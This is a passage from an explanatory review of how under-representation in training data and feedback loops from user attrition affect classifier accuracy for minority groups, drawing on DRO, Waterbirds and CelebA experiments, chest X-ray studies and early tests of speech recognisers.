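Hashimoto and colleagues found the same effect when they simulated a classifier on two groups of points drawn from different regions of a plane. One straight boundary classifies both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone is only 50% accurate on the other. The groups started at equal size, with 1,000 users each. Each gained 1,000 new users per round, and users left in proportion to their group's error rate. ERM started with similar, high accuracy on both groups. Random fluctuations then made one group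 slightly smaller, and retraining moved the boundary in favour of the larger group. In most of the ten runs, the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 almost none of the sample came from that group.

### When the feedback runs away

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) uses the same retention equation and proves that once a group's share starts to move, it keeps moving in the same direction. The proof mainly requires that a rise in one group's share raises that group's retention and lowers the other's. This condition fails if the model is flexible enough to fit both groups separately and has plenty of data, since the shares then have no effect on the losses. If the problem is too little data, the number of examples matters more than the share, and steady arrivals keep that number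 above a minimum. Recognisers that can tell women's and men's voices apart are therefore less exposed to this feedback than the one-parameter example suggests.

A fairness constraint may not stop this process. If people leave because of errors, but the engineers equalise how often each group receives a positive decision, one group can still have more errors and shrink. Zhang and colleagues show that such constraints can make the imbalance worse. They recommend choosing a constraint that equalises whatever makes users stay, which requires knowing why people leave.

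*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) assumes that a group's share of users grows when its accuracy is above the others' and shrinks when it is below, with no fixed stream of arrivals. If engineers train the model once and never update it, the share of the group with the highest initial accuracy approaches 100%. Average accuracy rises even though the model hasn't changed, because the people it served badly are leaving. In the earlier example, with error rates of 5% for 90% of users and 25% for the rest, the average error would fall from 7% to 5% if the smaller group left. A company that tracks only the average could mistake this for an improvement in the model.

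Retraining with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser can create a mixed population in which the groups have equal accuracy, but Saig and Rosenfeld prove that this balance is unstable. Limited data, label noise that affects groups differently, and training on a substitute for the error rate (such as the logarithmic loss used for recognisers) can all stabilise it. Real systems are therefore less certain to be unstable than idealised ones. Equal accuracy among current users is also weak evidence of fairness if other groups have already left.

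Arrivals may also depend on the current users, for instance when people invite their friends. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a simulation that began with 495 users in one group and 505 in another. The larger group had a 50% chance of receiving a recommendation and the smaller group 40%, and newcomers were more likely to join whichever group was already more common. The larger group became heavily over-represented. *Stay or Stray* (2026) also lets the arrival rates of majority and niche users change along with the classifier. Word of mouth removes the steady arrivals that keep the groups from diverging in the model of Hashimoto and colleagues.

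### Protection without group labels

A company often doesn't know which group a user belongs to. Group DRO, a later method, needs that label for each training example. Hashimoto and colleagues instead propose a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) that protects against every moderate reweighting of the data. Give each example a weight w, with an average weight of 1, and let an imaginary opponent choose the weights that make the loss as large as possible:

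$$R_{\text{dro}}(\theta; r) = \max_{w \ge 0}\; E[\,w\,\ell\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[w] = 1,\;\; E[(w-1)^2] \le r$$

The quantity $E[(w-1)^2]$ is the chi-square distance between the reweighted data and the original, and r is the largest distance allowed. Engineers choose the parameters θ that minimise the worst-case expected loss within that distance.

The method covers unknown groups because focusing on one group is a way of reweighting the data. For a group with share α that doesn't overlap with the others, this means giving its members a weight of 1/α and everyone else 0. If r is large enough to permit these weights, the group's risk cannot exceed $R_{\text{dro}}$. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that $r = (1/\alpha - 1)^2$ is enough for a minority group, which gives 81 for a group with a tenth of the data. Calculating the distance directly for these weights gives only 1/α − 1,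 or 9, so their radius is larger than necessary. Engineers need a lower limit on the smallest group's share, but they don't need group labels.

In practice, they pick a threshold η and minimise the average of

$$\max(\ell - \eta,\, 0)^2$$

Examples with a loss below η drop out of the objective, and those far above it count disproportionately. The engineers try several values of η and keep the one with the lowest bound on the worst case. This objective works with ordinary gradient-based training, so it would be fairly easy to add to a recogniser.

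In the simulation above, DRO kept accuracy at about 80% where ERM had failed. Even for a group with only 1% of the data, it was 75% accurate. Hashimoto and colleagues also give a condition under which a group's share stays above a chosen minimum. Suppose a group starts with a share above 10% and supplies 20% of new users, no group keeps more than 90% of its users per round, and the total number of users is within the theorem's limit. Keeping at least 80% of that group's users per round is enough to hold its share above 10%. The researchers acknowledge that such conditions are hard to verify in practice.

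DRO's weakness is that high-loss examples need not come from a badly served group. If a few members of a well-served group have very high losses, DRO may concentrate on them. Corrupted data can also look like data from a neglected minority, a problem that Hashimoto and colleagues leave open. In speech training, a recording with the wrong transcript would have a high loss whoever was speaking, and DRO would give it extra weight.

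### The autocomplete experiment

To test the idea on people, Hashimoto and colleagues built systems that suggest the next word as someone types. The training text was 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. They set the African-American English share at 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%, and trained one system with ERM and one with DRO at each share.

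Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one dialect on an on-screen keyboard with suggestions. Fifty workers tested each combination of system and dialect, for 1,000 responses. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The researchers used the yes-or-no answers as retention rates in the model to simulate what would happen over time.

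For the minority dialect, the median satisfaction rating was 3.7 with ERM and 4.0 with DRO, and retention was 70% with ERM and 85% with DRO. For the majority dialect, both measures were only slightly lower with DRO. The difference in simulated user numbers was larger because it compounded from round to round. The workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference the training loss did not reflect.

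This experiment is better evidence about user satisfaction than about whether retraining widens a gap. It assigned dialects to workers at random, so a worker typing African-American English didn't necessarily speak it. Nobody left a product, and no system was retrained on data from the workers who said they would stay.

### Do badly served users leave?

In the largest controlled experiment on whether worse results drive users away, Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, split 2.2 million users of a commercial search engine into two groups and gave one a deliberately worse ranking for 47 days. Users with the worse ranking were active on 4.500 days on average, compared with 4.515 for the others, and were no more likely to abandon the search engine. Many barely noticed a change because their top results were the same. Among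 about 5,000 users who got clearly worse results after the third week, daily sessions fell by 5% at first and by as much as 20% later.

The affected users sent more queries for about a week as they reworded failed searches, then used the service less. A group that encounters more errors may therefore supply more data at first, the opposite of what the retention model implies.

In *Prediction of Prospective User Engagement with Intelligent Assistants*, Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2016) studied logs from Yahoo Japan's voice assistant. Of the 275,630 people who used it more than once in an eight-week period, 71,330 (26%) did not use it in the next eight weeks. Error messages had little weight in a statistical model of future use, −0.03 compared with 0.67 for the number of past sessions. But the assistant shows these messages when it has no suitable reply, so they are a poor count of recognition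 errors. The weights in a predictive model also do not measure cause and effect.

The closest evidence of a badly served group leaving comes from a panel discussion reported in Internet News' *Voice Search Faces Hurdles in Mobile*. Johan Schalkwyk, who managed Google's mobile speech team, said the company had launched its mobile search worldwide while optimising it for American English. Users in Britain and Australia got worse results and were less likely to return. The report gives no figures for this difference, and users in those countries may have differed from American users in other ways.

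Interviews suggest that people often keep using a voice assistant after it makes errors. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, found that users commonly stopped using an assistant for the task it had failed at, kept using it for simpler ones, and later tried the task again. Failures in a second language had longer-lasting effects and led people to give up on using the assistant in that language. That would remove their speech in that language from the data even though they remained users. The interviewees were all current users, so the interviews excluded anyone who had left because of errors.

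Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Twenty-eight said they changed how they spoke in order to be understood. These participants, too, were current users, and the researchers had chosen them partly because they blamed errors on their own speech. If a company retrained on such recordings, it would have these users' voices but less of their ordinary speech, so a gap could persist even if no one stopped using the technology.

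### Where the retraining data come from

The loop also requires that new training data come from the people who stay. This is plausible for search engines. *Measuring Service Level Learning Effects in Search via Query Randomized Experiments* describes a system that learns mainly from users' behaviour which results are relevant. Speech developers can likewise learn from voice-search logs, but they can also buy or record speech from people who have never used the product. A recogniser trained only on audiobooks, such as those in LibriSpeech, gets no data from its users, so their departure cannot affect its next version.

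No published study appears to have followed a deployed speech recogniser from its errors on a group, to that group's users leaving, to the errors of the retrained system. Disparity amplification in speech recognition is therefore still a hypothesis. The studies above also do not compare how often women and men leave because of recognition errors, so for women there is no direct evidence of even the first step, from errors to leaving.

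## Experiments on image, text and medical classifiers

Most controlled experiments on ERM and small groups use images or text, because researchers can label every example's group and then change each group's share of the data. In the best-known tests, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) compared ERM with group DRO. ERM did badly on small groups in every test, but researchers later found that how badly it does depends heavily on how engineers tune the model.

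### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one image collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. They put 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The background is therefore spuriously correlated with the label, and it is misleading in the other 5% of images. They then trained a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

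| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The CelebA training set contains 162,770 images of celebrities' faces. The classifier predicts whether the person has blond hair, which is spuriously correlated with gender, since 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. The smallest group is the 1,387 blond men, less than 1% of the data.

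Men make up 42% of the photographs in CelebA, but few of the men are blond. A classifier that labeled every man "not blond" would be correct for 98% of men and wrong for every blond man. In both datasets, the group with the worst results is defined by an attribute and the correct label together, such as men who are blond, whereas women in speech data are grouped by gender alone.

Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, an image network already trained on the large general collection ImageNet, and trained it further on each dataset until it fitted nearly every example. With ERM, average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%. Accuracy on the training images was at least 99.9% even for the worst group, so the network failed that group only on new images.

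A third test used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" are a misleading cue, because 76% of the pairs with one in the second sentence are contradictions. BERT, a pre-trained language model, was 82.5% accurate on average and 65.7% accurate on the worst group.

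### Why the background lowers the average loss

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images (95%) and wrong on the other 240. One that used only the bird, and was right 90% of the time in every group, would have lower average accuracy but much higher worst-group accuracy. ERM would select the first because it minimizes average loss.

A real network can use both the bird's shape and the background, but combining them to minimize average error still harms accuracy on birds that appear against unusual backgrounds. On land backgrounds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1 in the training data. Suppose a partly hidden bird has a shape that is 20 times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. The odds are still about 3 to 1 that a bird of this shape on land is a landbird, so answering "landbird" minimizes expected mistakes.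 That answer is right for about three in four such images, but it misclassifies every waterbird among them.

In images with water backgrounds, waterbirds outnumber landbirds by only 5.7 to 1. Evidence of the same strength for a landbird would outweigh that background, which helps explain why the classifier does worst on waterbirds on land.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a general version of this trade-off for ERM in linear regression. Relying on the spurious feature can lower the loss on new data from the same distribution as the training data. Testing a model on more data of the same kind therefore won't reveal the problem unless someone breaks the results down by group.

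### Group DRO and why it needs regularisation

Group DRO replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

It needs group labels for the training examples but not for new cases. The training procedure keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to 1. At each step it picks a group at random, draws an example from it, and makes three changes:

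$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell}, \qquad q \leftarrow \frac{q}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$$

The first raises the group's weight by an amount that depends on its loss, the second rescales all the weights so they sum to 1 again, and the third is an ordinary gradient step multiplied by the group's weight. The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes.

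Suppose four groups start with equal weights, $\eta_q = 0.1$, and one group has a loss of 2 while the others have 0.1. If those losses stayed fixed, the first group would have about 94% of the weight after 20 updates per group. In practice, its loss falls as training concentrates on it, and the weight shifts to whichever group then has the highest loss. The procedure adds less than 5% to computing time. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that, for convex losses, it approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after T steps.

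With ordinary settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds but did not improve it on CelebA. This is because a network that fits every training example has a training loss close to zero on every group, so it is already near the optimum for both average loss and worst-group loss.

Regularisation is any technique that limits how closely a model fits its training data. In separate experiments, Sagawa and colleagues set the penalty on large parameters at 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual strength and stopped training after a single pass through the data.

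| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Average accuracy was between 91% and 98% in all twelve cases. Once the network could no longer fit every example, the objective determined which ones it got wrong. The strong penalty made group DRO work but made ERM worse. With that penalty, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, even on the training images, was 35.7% under ERM and 97.5% under group DRO.

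Even with the strong penalty, training and test accuracy differed by 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. To account for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where C is a tuned constant and $n_g$ is the group's size. The term is larger for smaller groups, so they get more weight in training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

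Imperfect group labels can still improve worst-group accuracy. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, lower than the 86.7% with the right labels but about twice ERM's figure.

### When a large model memorises the minority

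A simpler remedy is to weight each example by the inverse of its group's share of the training data, so that every group counts equally in the average. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this reweighting on models of different sizes in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. Larger models had lower average error but higher worst-group error.

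On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors above 60%. The Waterbirds experiment used a simpler classifier on top of a fixed network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a version with only 90 features, and no version that fitted all the training data got below 42.4%.

The large networks classified every blond man in the training set correctly but misclassified most new ones. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising. The model fits a training image using details that don't help it classify any other.

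Their explanation rests on how many examples each solution has to memorise. Suppose there are 3,000 training examples, and the spurious feature is misleading for 10% of them. A model that relies on it must memorise 300 exceptions. Suppose the genuine feature is noisy and points to the wrong answer for 16% of the examples in every group. A model that relies on it must memorise 480. Memorising requires larger parameters, and training tends towards the solution with the smallest ones, so the model uses the spurious feature. If the exceptions made up 20% of the data, the counts would be 600 and 480, and the genuine feature would require less memorising. (These counts leave out constants that affect the exact crossing point.)

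In simulations with 3,000 examples and a 10% minority, the largest models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the researchers made the groups equal in size, or replaced the spurious feature with noise, larger models no longer did worse. They also prove that a large enough linear model can have a worst-group error of at least two thirds where a small one stays below a quarter, but the proof requires the majority to make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples.

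Reweighting fails in large models for a related reason. Consider a linear classifier trained with logistic loss. Let m be an example's margin, its distance on the correct side of the boundary, and let s be the overall size of the parameters. When s is large, the example's loss is roughly $e^{-sm}$. Multiplying that loss by a weight c gives

$$c\,e^{-sm} = e^{-s\left(m - \frac{\ln c}{s}\right)}$$

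The weight therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by ln(c)/s. Once every example is on the correct side, training can keep lowering the loss by making s larger, and the effect of the weight shrinks. A weight of 62 amounts to a shift of 0.41 when s is 10 and 0.004 when s is 1,000. In the limit, the classifier is the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible:

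$$\hat w = \arg\max_{\|w\| = 1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)$$

Neither the weights nor the groups' shares appear in this formula, so reweighted training and plain ERM reach the same classifier.

Engineers can reduce worst-group error by randomly removing examples from the larger groups until all groups are the size of the smallest. This leaves fewer majority examples to memorise, so relying on the genuine feature becomes the easier option. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the small reweighted network trained on all the images. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a similar benefit for a maximum-margin classifier when the data contain occasional extreme values.

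Larger models do not necessarily do worse on small groups. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several networks trained with plain ERM. Larger models never did clearly worse on the worst group. Pre-trained networks did steadily better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI as they grew, while size made little difference without pre-training. In the earlier experiments, larger size hurt the models trained with reweighting, since plain ERM had done badly at every size.

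### Better tuning and balanced data

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, gave every method the same generous tuning. They tried 50 random combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size, repeated each five times, and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Tuned ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. In their own tuned comparison, Sagawa and colleagues had reported 63.7% and 47.8% for ERM. (The table of Waterbirds group sizes in the paper by Idrissi and colleagues swaps the two kinds of bird.)

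Much of the original gap on these two datasets therefore came from the training settings and not from the average objective alone. However, choosing the settings this way requires a validation set with group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points on average over four datasets, and group DRO's by 14.9. An engineer without group labels is likely to get worst-group accuracy closer to these lower levels.

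Subsampling, which discards data from the larger groups, worked almost as well as group DRO. Over the four datasets, mean worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ERM, 78.8% for subsampling and 80.5% for group DRO. Subsampling took 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39. It also depended less on regularisation. When the choice was restricted to lightly regularised models, reweighting lost 12 points and subsampling only 1.5, as expected from the margin argument.

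The main exception was MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 78.0%, 8.4 points above the next best method. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs have one of the negation words in the second sentence, so most of the data lacks the misleading cue. Balancing the six groups by subsampling leaves less than 5% of the pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing so much data cancels the benefit of removing the cue.

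### What the network has already learned

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land might not have learned to recognise waterbirds, or it might recognise them but give the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) distinguished between these possibilities in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by testing Waterbirds classifiers on the same birds against a plain grey background.

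| Training data | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Networks trained with ERM had learned to recognise the birds almost equally well in every case, even when the training data contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. A shortage of minority examples therefore does not explain the failure on this dataset, at least for a network pretrained on ImageNet.

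The final layer of such a network is a linear classifier that combines features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers of a network trained with ERM and replaced the final layer with one trained on a small held-out set with groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about 4 points on each. Retraining the final layer on the original training images instead of held-out ones worked noticeably less well.

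| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| ERM, Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| ERM, Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
| Equal groups by discarding data, Idrissi and colleagues | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO, Idrissi and colleagues | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| New final layer, Kirichenko and colleagues | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

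Pre-training isn't the whole explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pairs of stacked pictures. The top picture was an easy but misleading cue, and the bottom one determined the label. When the cue matched the label in 99% of the training data, a new final layer could recover the harder feature almost perfectly. It failed only when the cue always matched the label and the bottom picture was much harder to recognise than the top one (a photograph of a car or truck beneath a handwritten 0 or 1).

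If the same held for speech, a recogniser that did badly on a group might already have learned most of the features it needed for that group, and retraining it on a small balanced set could fix the problem. But a spurious background is easy to down-weight, whereas a group whose speech sounds differ from everyone else's may need features that the recogniser cannot learn from the majority's data.

### Recent work and larger pre-trained models

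The gap persists on these benchmarks. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies between 20% and 84% for ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA, depending on the network and settings, and averages between 63% and 95% for methods designed to protect small groups. These figures come from retraining only the final layer, and they exclude 33 of the 200 runs because those runs fell below a minimum accuracy.

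*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority group between training and testing. Most of the existing protective methods it compared lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy, because good performance on the 56 minority waterbirds in the training set did not carry over to other kinds of waterbird.

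The largest study of pre-trained models, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), tested 194 models that match images to written descriptions, without training them further. Each model chose between phrases such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair" and "a photo of a person with black hair". Besides CelebA, the study used UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the background and a nearby object can mislead a model about the type of car.

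| Rank correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tend to differ from smaller ones in more than size, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in the size of the image network. On average, the larger models scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with about as many gains as losses. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86% on UrbanCars.

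Filtering the training data seems to matter more than size. Models trained on a filtered set of about two billion images had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Those models also differed in design, but filtered data also gave better results in comparisons that held the type of model and the image settings fixed. None of these results measure under-representation directly, because nobody counted how many blond men or oddly placed cars were in the training data.

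The evidence on size is more favourable for language models. On MultiNLI, *AGRO* (2022) found that larger and better pre-trained models had higher average and worst-group accuracy under ERM, but the gap between the two did not change. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images on 124 misleading patterns found in real photographs, and even the strongest models often relied on those patterns. Training on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before, but somewhat reduced overall performance.

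### Women's share of chest X-rays

The closest parallel to the speech question comes from medicine. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) varied the share of women in a chest X-ray training set and tested the resulting classifiers separately on women and men. The groups here are defined by gender alone, not by gender combined with the correct answer.

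The main dataset, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases. Images of women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training set. The researchers kept the total number of training images fixed and gave the women's and men's sets the same number of images of each disease, so that neither the amount of data nor the frequency of disease could explain a difference. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits.

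They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a random image with the disease higher than a random one without it. A classifier trained only on men had a consistently lower AUC on women than one trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. When one gender made up 25% of the training data, its average AUC across the diseases was still significantly lower than with equal shares. The result also held for two other network designs and for CheXpert, a second large X-ray dataset.

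For each gender, training on equal shares of men's and women's images gave results that did not differ significantly from training on that gender alone. Raising women's share from 50% to 100% doubled the number of women's images but did not clearly improve results for women. This fits the scaling model of Rolf and colleagues, in which adding examples from a group has diminishing returns for that group.

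The significance tests treat the 20 splits as independent, but the splits reuse the same patients, so the tests probably overstate the certainty. Some patients also have far more images than others. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*, found as many as 184 from one person in the NIH data. They repeated the experiment on the six diseases labelled in both NIH and CheXpert, with one image per patient and training sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women.

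The share of women in the training set still affected the results, strongly for some diseases, but it was not the only cause of the gap. For most combinations of disease and dataset, classifiers did not always do better on the gender that made up the majority of the training set. On the NIH data, they detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) better in men even when every training image showed a woman. On CheXpert, they detected it better in women.

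One proposed cause was breast tissue, which can obscure the lower part of the lungs. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that this makes some X-rays harder for radiologists to read as well. Weng and colleagues tested this explanation by cropping the lower two fifths off every image, and the gaps remained. They also trained pneumothorax classifiers on each dataset and tested them on the other. Large gaps between men and women appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever dataset the classifier was trained on. This suggests that the gaps come more from something in the test data, such as wrong labels or differences between the patients, than from what the classifier learned.

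Chest drains are one possible explanation for the gaps between men and women. Doctors insert these tubes to treat pneumothorax, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. According to *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), 49.5% of the men with pneumothorax in an NIH sample had a drain, compared with 42.8% of the women, which would make the men's cases easier to detect. In CheXpert, drains were equally common among men and women with the disease, but among patients without it, 23.0% of men had one compared with 14.7% of women, which would produce more false alarms for men. Weng and colleagues found gaps in the same directions, though these percentages alone don't prove that drains caused them.

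Later audits still often find lower accuracy for women. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.798 for women and 0.853 for men on CheXpert, and links this to the larger number of men in the data. It did not vary the share of women in the data, so it cannot separate the effect of that imbalance from the effects of the labels, chest drains or mix of diseases.

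Experiments that varied groups' shares of the training data suggest that the effect depends on the task. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* trained models of normal brain anatomy with up to ten times as many scans of one sex as of the other. Errors tended to be lower for the over-represented sex, and the difference grew with the imbalance, but the effect was small. In Alloula and colleagues' experiments, X-ray patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the original training data, but giving them a larger share of the retraining data did not lower the model's loss on them.

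Balancing the training data can also reduce accuracy. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* compared sex-balanced with unbalanced training data for two heart conditions. For coronary artery disease, balanced data reduced the share of women's cases that the models missed from 24.9% to 4.8%. For heart failure, however, average accuracy fell from 84.2% to 76.0%, and men's accuracy fell by about 11 points. The study suggests that the signs of heart failure may conflict between women and men, which would make this a conflict over shared parameters. The datasets were small, so the result may not apply to models trained on many thousands of examples.

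## Outside tests of commercial speech products, 2004 to 2017

Larrazabal and colleagues could set women's share of the X-ray training data and measure the effect on the classifier. Outside testers of a commercial speech recogniser can't change its training data and usually don't know what the data contain. They can only give it speech and count the errors. The studies usually cited as proof of gender bias in speech recognition are outside tests. Two tested medical software, in 2004 and 2007, and two by the linguist Rachael Tatman tested YouTube's automatic captions.

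*Gender differences in speech recognition performance* (Noyes and Frankish, 1989) had already reported a significant difference between men's and women's recognition rates, along with a number of users, all women, whom the software recognised exceptionally badly. Noyes and Frankish's explanation concerned pronunciation rather than training data. Recognisers of the time needed people to pronounce words the same way each time, and they thought this consistency might differ by gender.

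### Medical software

*A field study of the impact of gender and user's technical experience* (Rodger and Pendharkar, 2004) tested 33 people on a voice-activated application for tracking medical information. Gender, experience with computers and the combination of the two all affected how well the recogniser worked. The abstract doesn't give the direction or size of the gender effect. ArnoldIT's blog post *Gender Bias in Voice Recognition Software* (2017) lists "a medical tracking system" among products with a history of understanding men better. That probably refers to this study, but it is weak, second-hand evidence that the recogniser worked better for men, and it doesn't show how large the difference was.

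The combined effect means that the gap between women and men differed between experienced and inexperienced computer users, which makes a single gender figure hard to interpret. A sample with another mix of experience could have produced a larger gap, a smaller one or possibly one in the opposite direction. The sample was also small. If half the 33 users were women, Herron and colleagues' sample-size formula implies that the study could reliably detect only a gap of about one between-speaker standard deviation or more.

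Far more is known about the 2007 study. Syed Ali, a radiology resident at the University of Maryland, and colleagues presented it at the annual meeting of the American Roentgen Ray Society, a radiologists' association. According to *ARRS study*, a report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the new dictation software in Ali's department seemed to make more errors for women than for men. The researchers recruited five male and five female residents, all native English speakers, and trained them on a commercial product. Each resident then dictated the same ten radiology reports, 2,123 words in total, at a normal pace and without correcting mistakes.

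| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 5 | 5 |
| Dictated reports | 50 | 50 |
| Mean error rate | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| Standard deviation | 3.3 points | 4.4 points |
| Lowest and highest rate | 2.5% and 13.9% | 1.5% and 20.6% |

The difference in means is 1.8 percentage points, or about 38 extra errors over the 2,123 words. Women dictated both the most accurate report and the least accurate one (Diagnostic Imaging, *Study finds female radiologists more prone to transcription errors*, 2007).

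These error rates aren't WERs, because Ali and colleagues didn't count substitutions separately. They added up inserted and deleted words and divided by the length of the report. A wrong word counted twice if they treated it as a deletion plus an insertion. If they ignored substitutions, "left" in place of "right" counted as no error, which would be a poor way to score a radiology report.

The researchers called the difference significant, but that depends on whether the reports are independent observations. Suppose the standard deviations in the table describe the 50 reports from each gender. If the reports are independent, the gap is 2.3 standard errors, just over the usual significance threshold of about 2. But only five people dictated each set of 50. If half of the variation came from lasting differences between speakers, the gap would be about 1.0 standard error, below the threshold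 of about 2.3 for a test on ten people. Even if speakers' true error rates had a standard deviation of only 3 points, a study would need more than 40 people of each gender to detect a 1.8-point gap reliably.

Ali was cautious about the cause. The male residents had slightly more medical training on average, and the speakers may have differed in volume, pitch and pace. Diagnostic Imaging's *Gender affects speech recognition accuracy rates* (2007) adds the possibility that the developers had tested the product differently for women and men, which is the closest any of these accounts comes to under-representation. Much of the practical advice was for women. In the society's press release, *Study evaluates transcription accuracy in men and women* (2007), Ali suggested that women might need to spend longer training on the system or change how they dictated. He also wanted vendors to improve their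 programs.

### The YouTube figures of 2016

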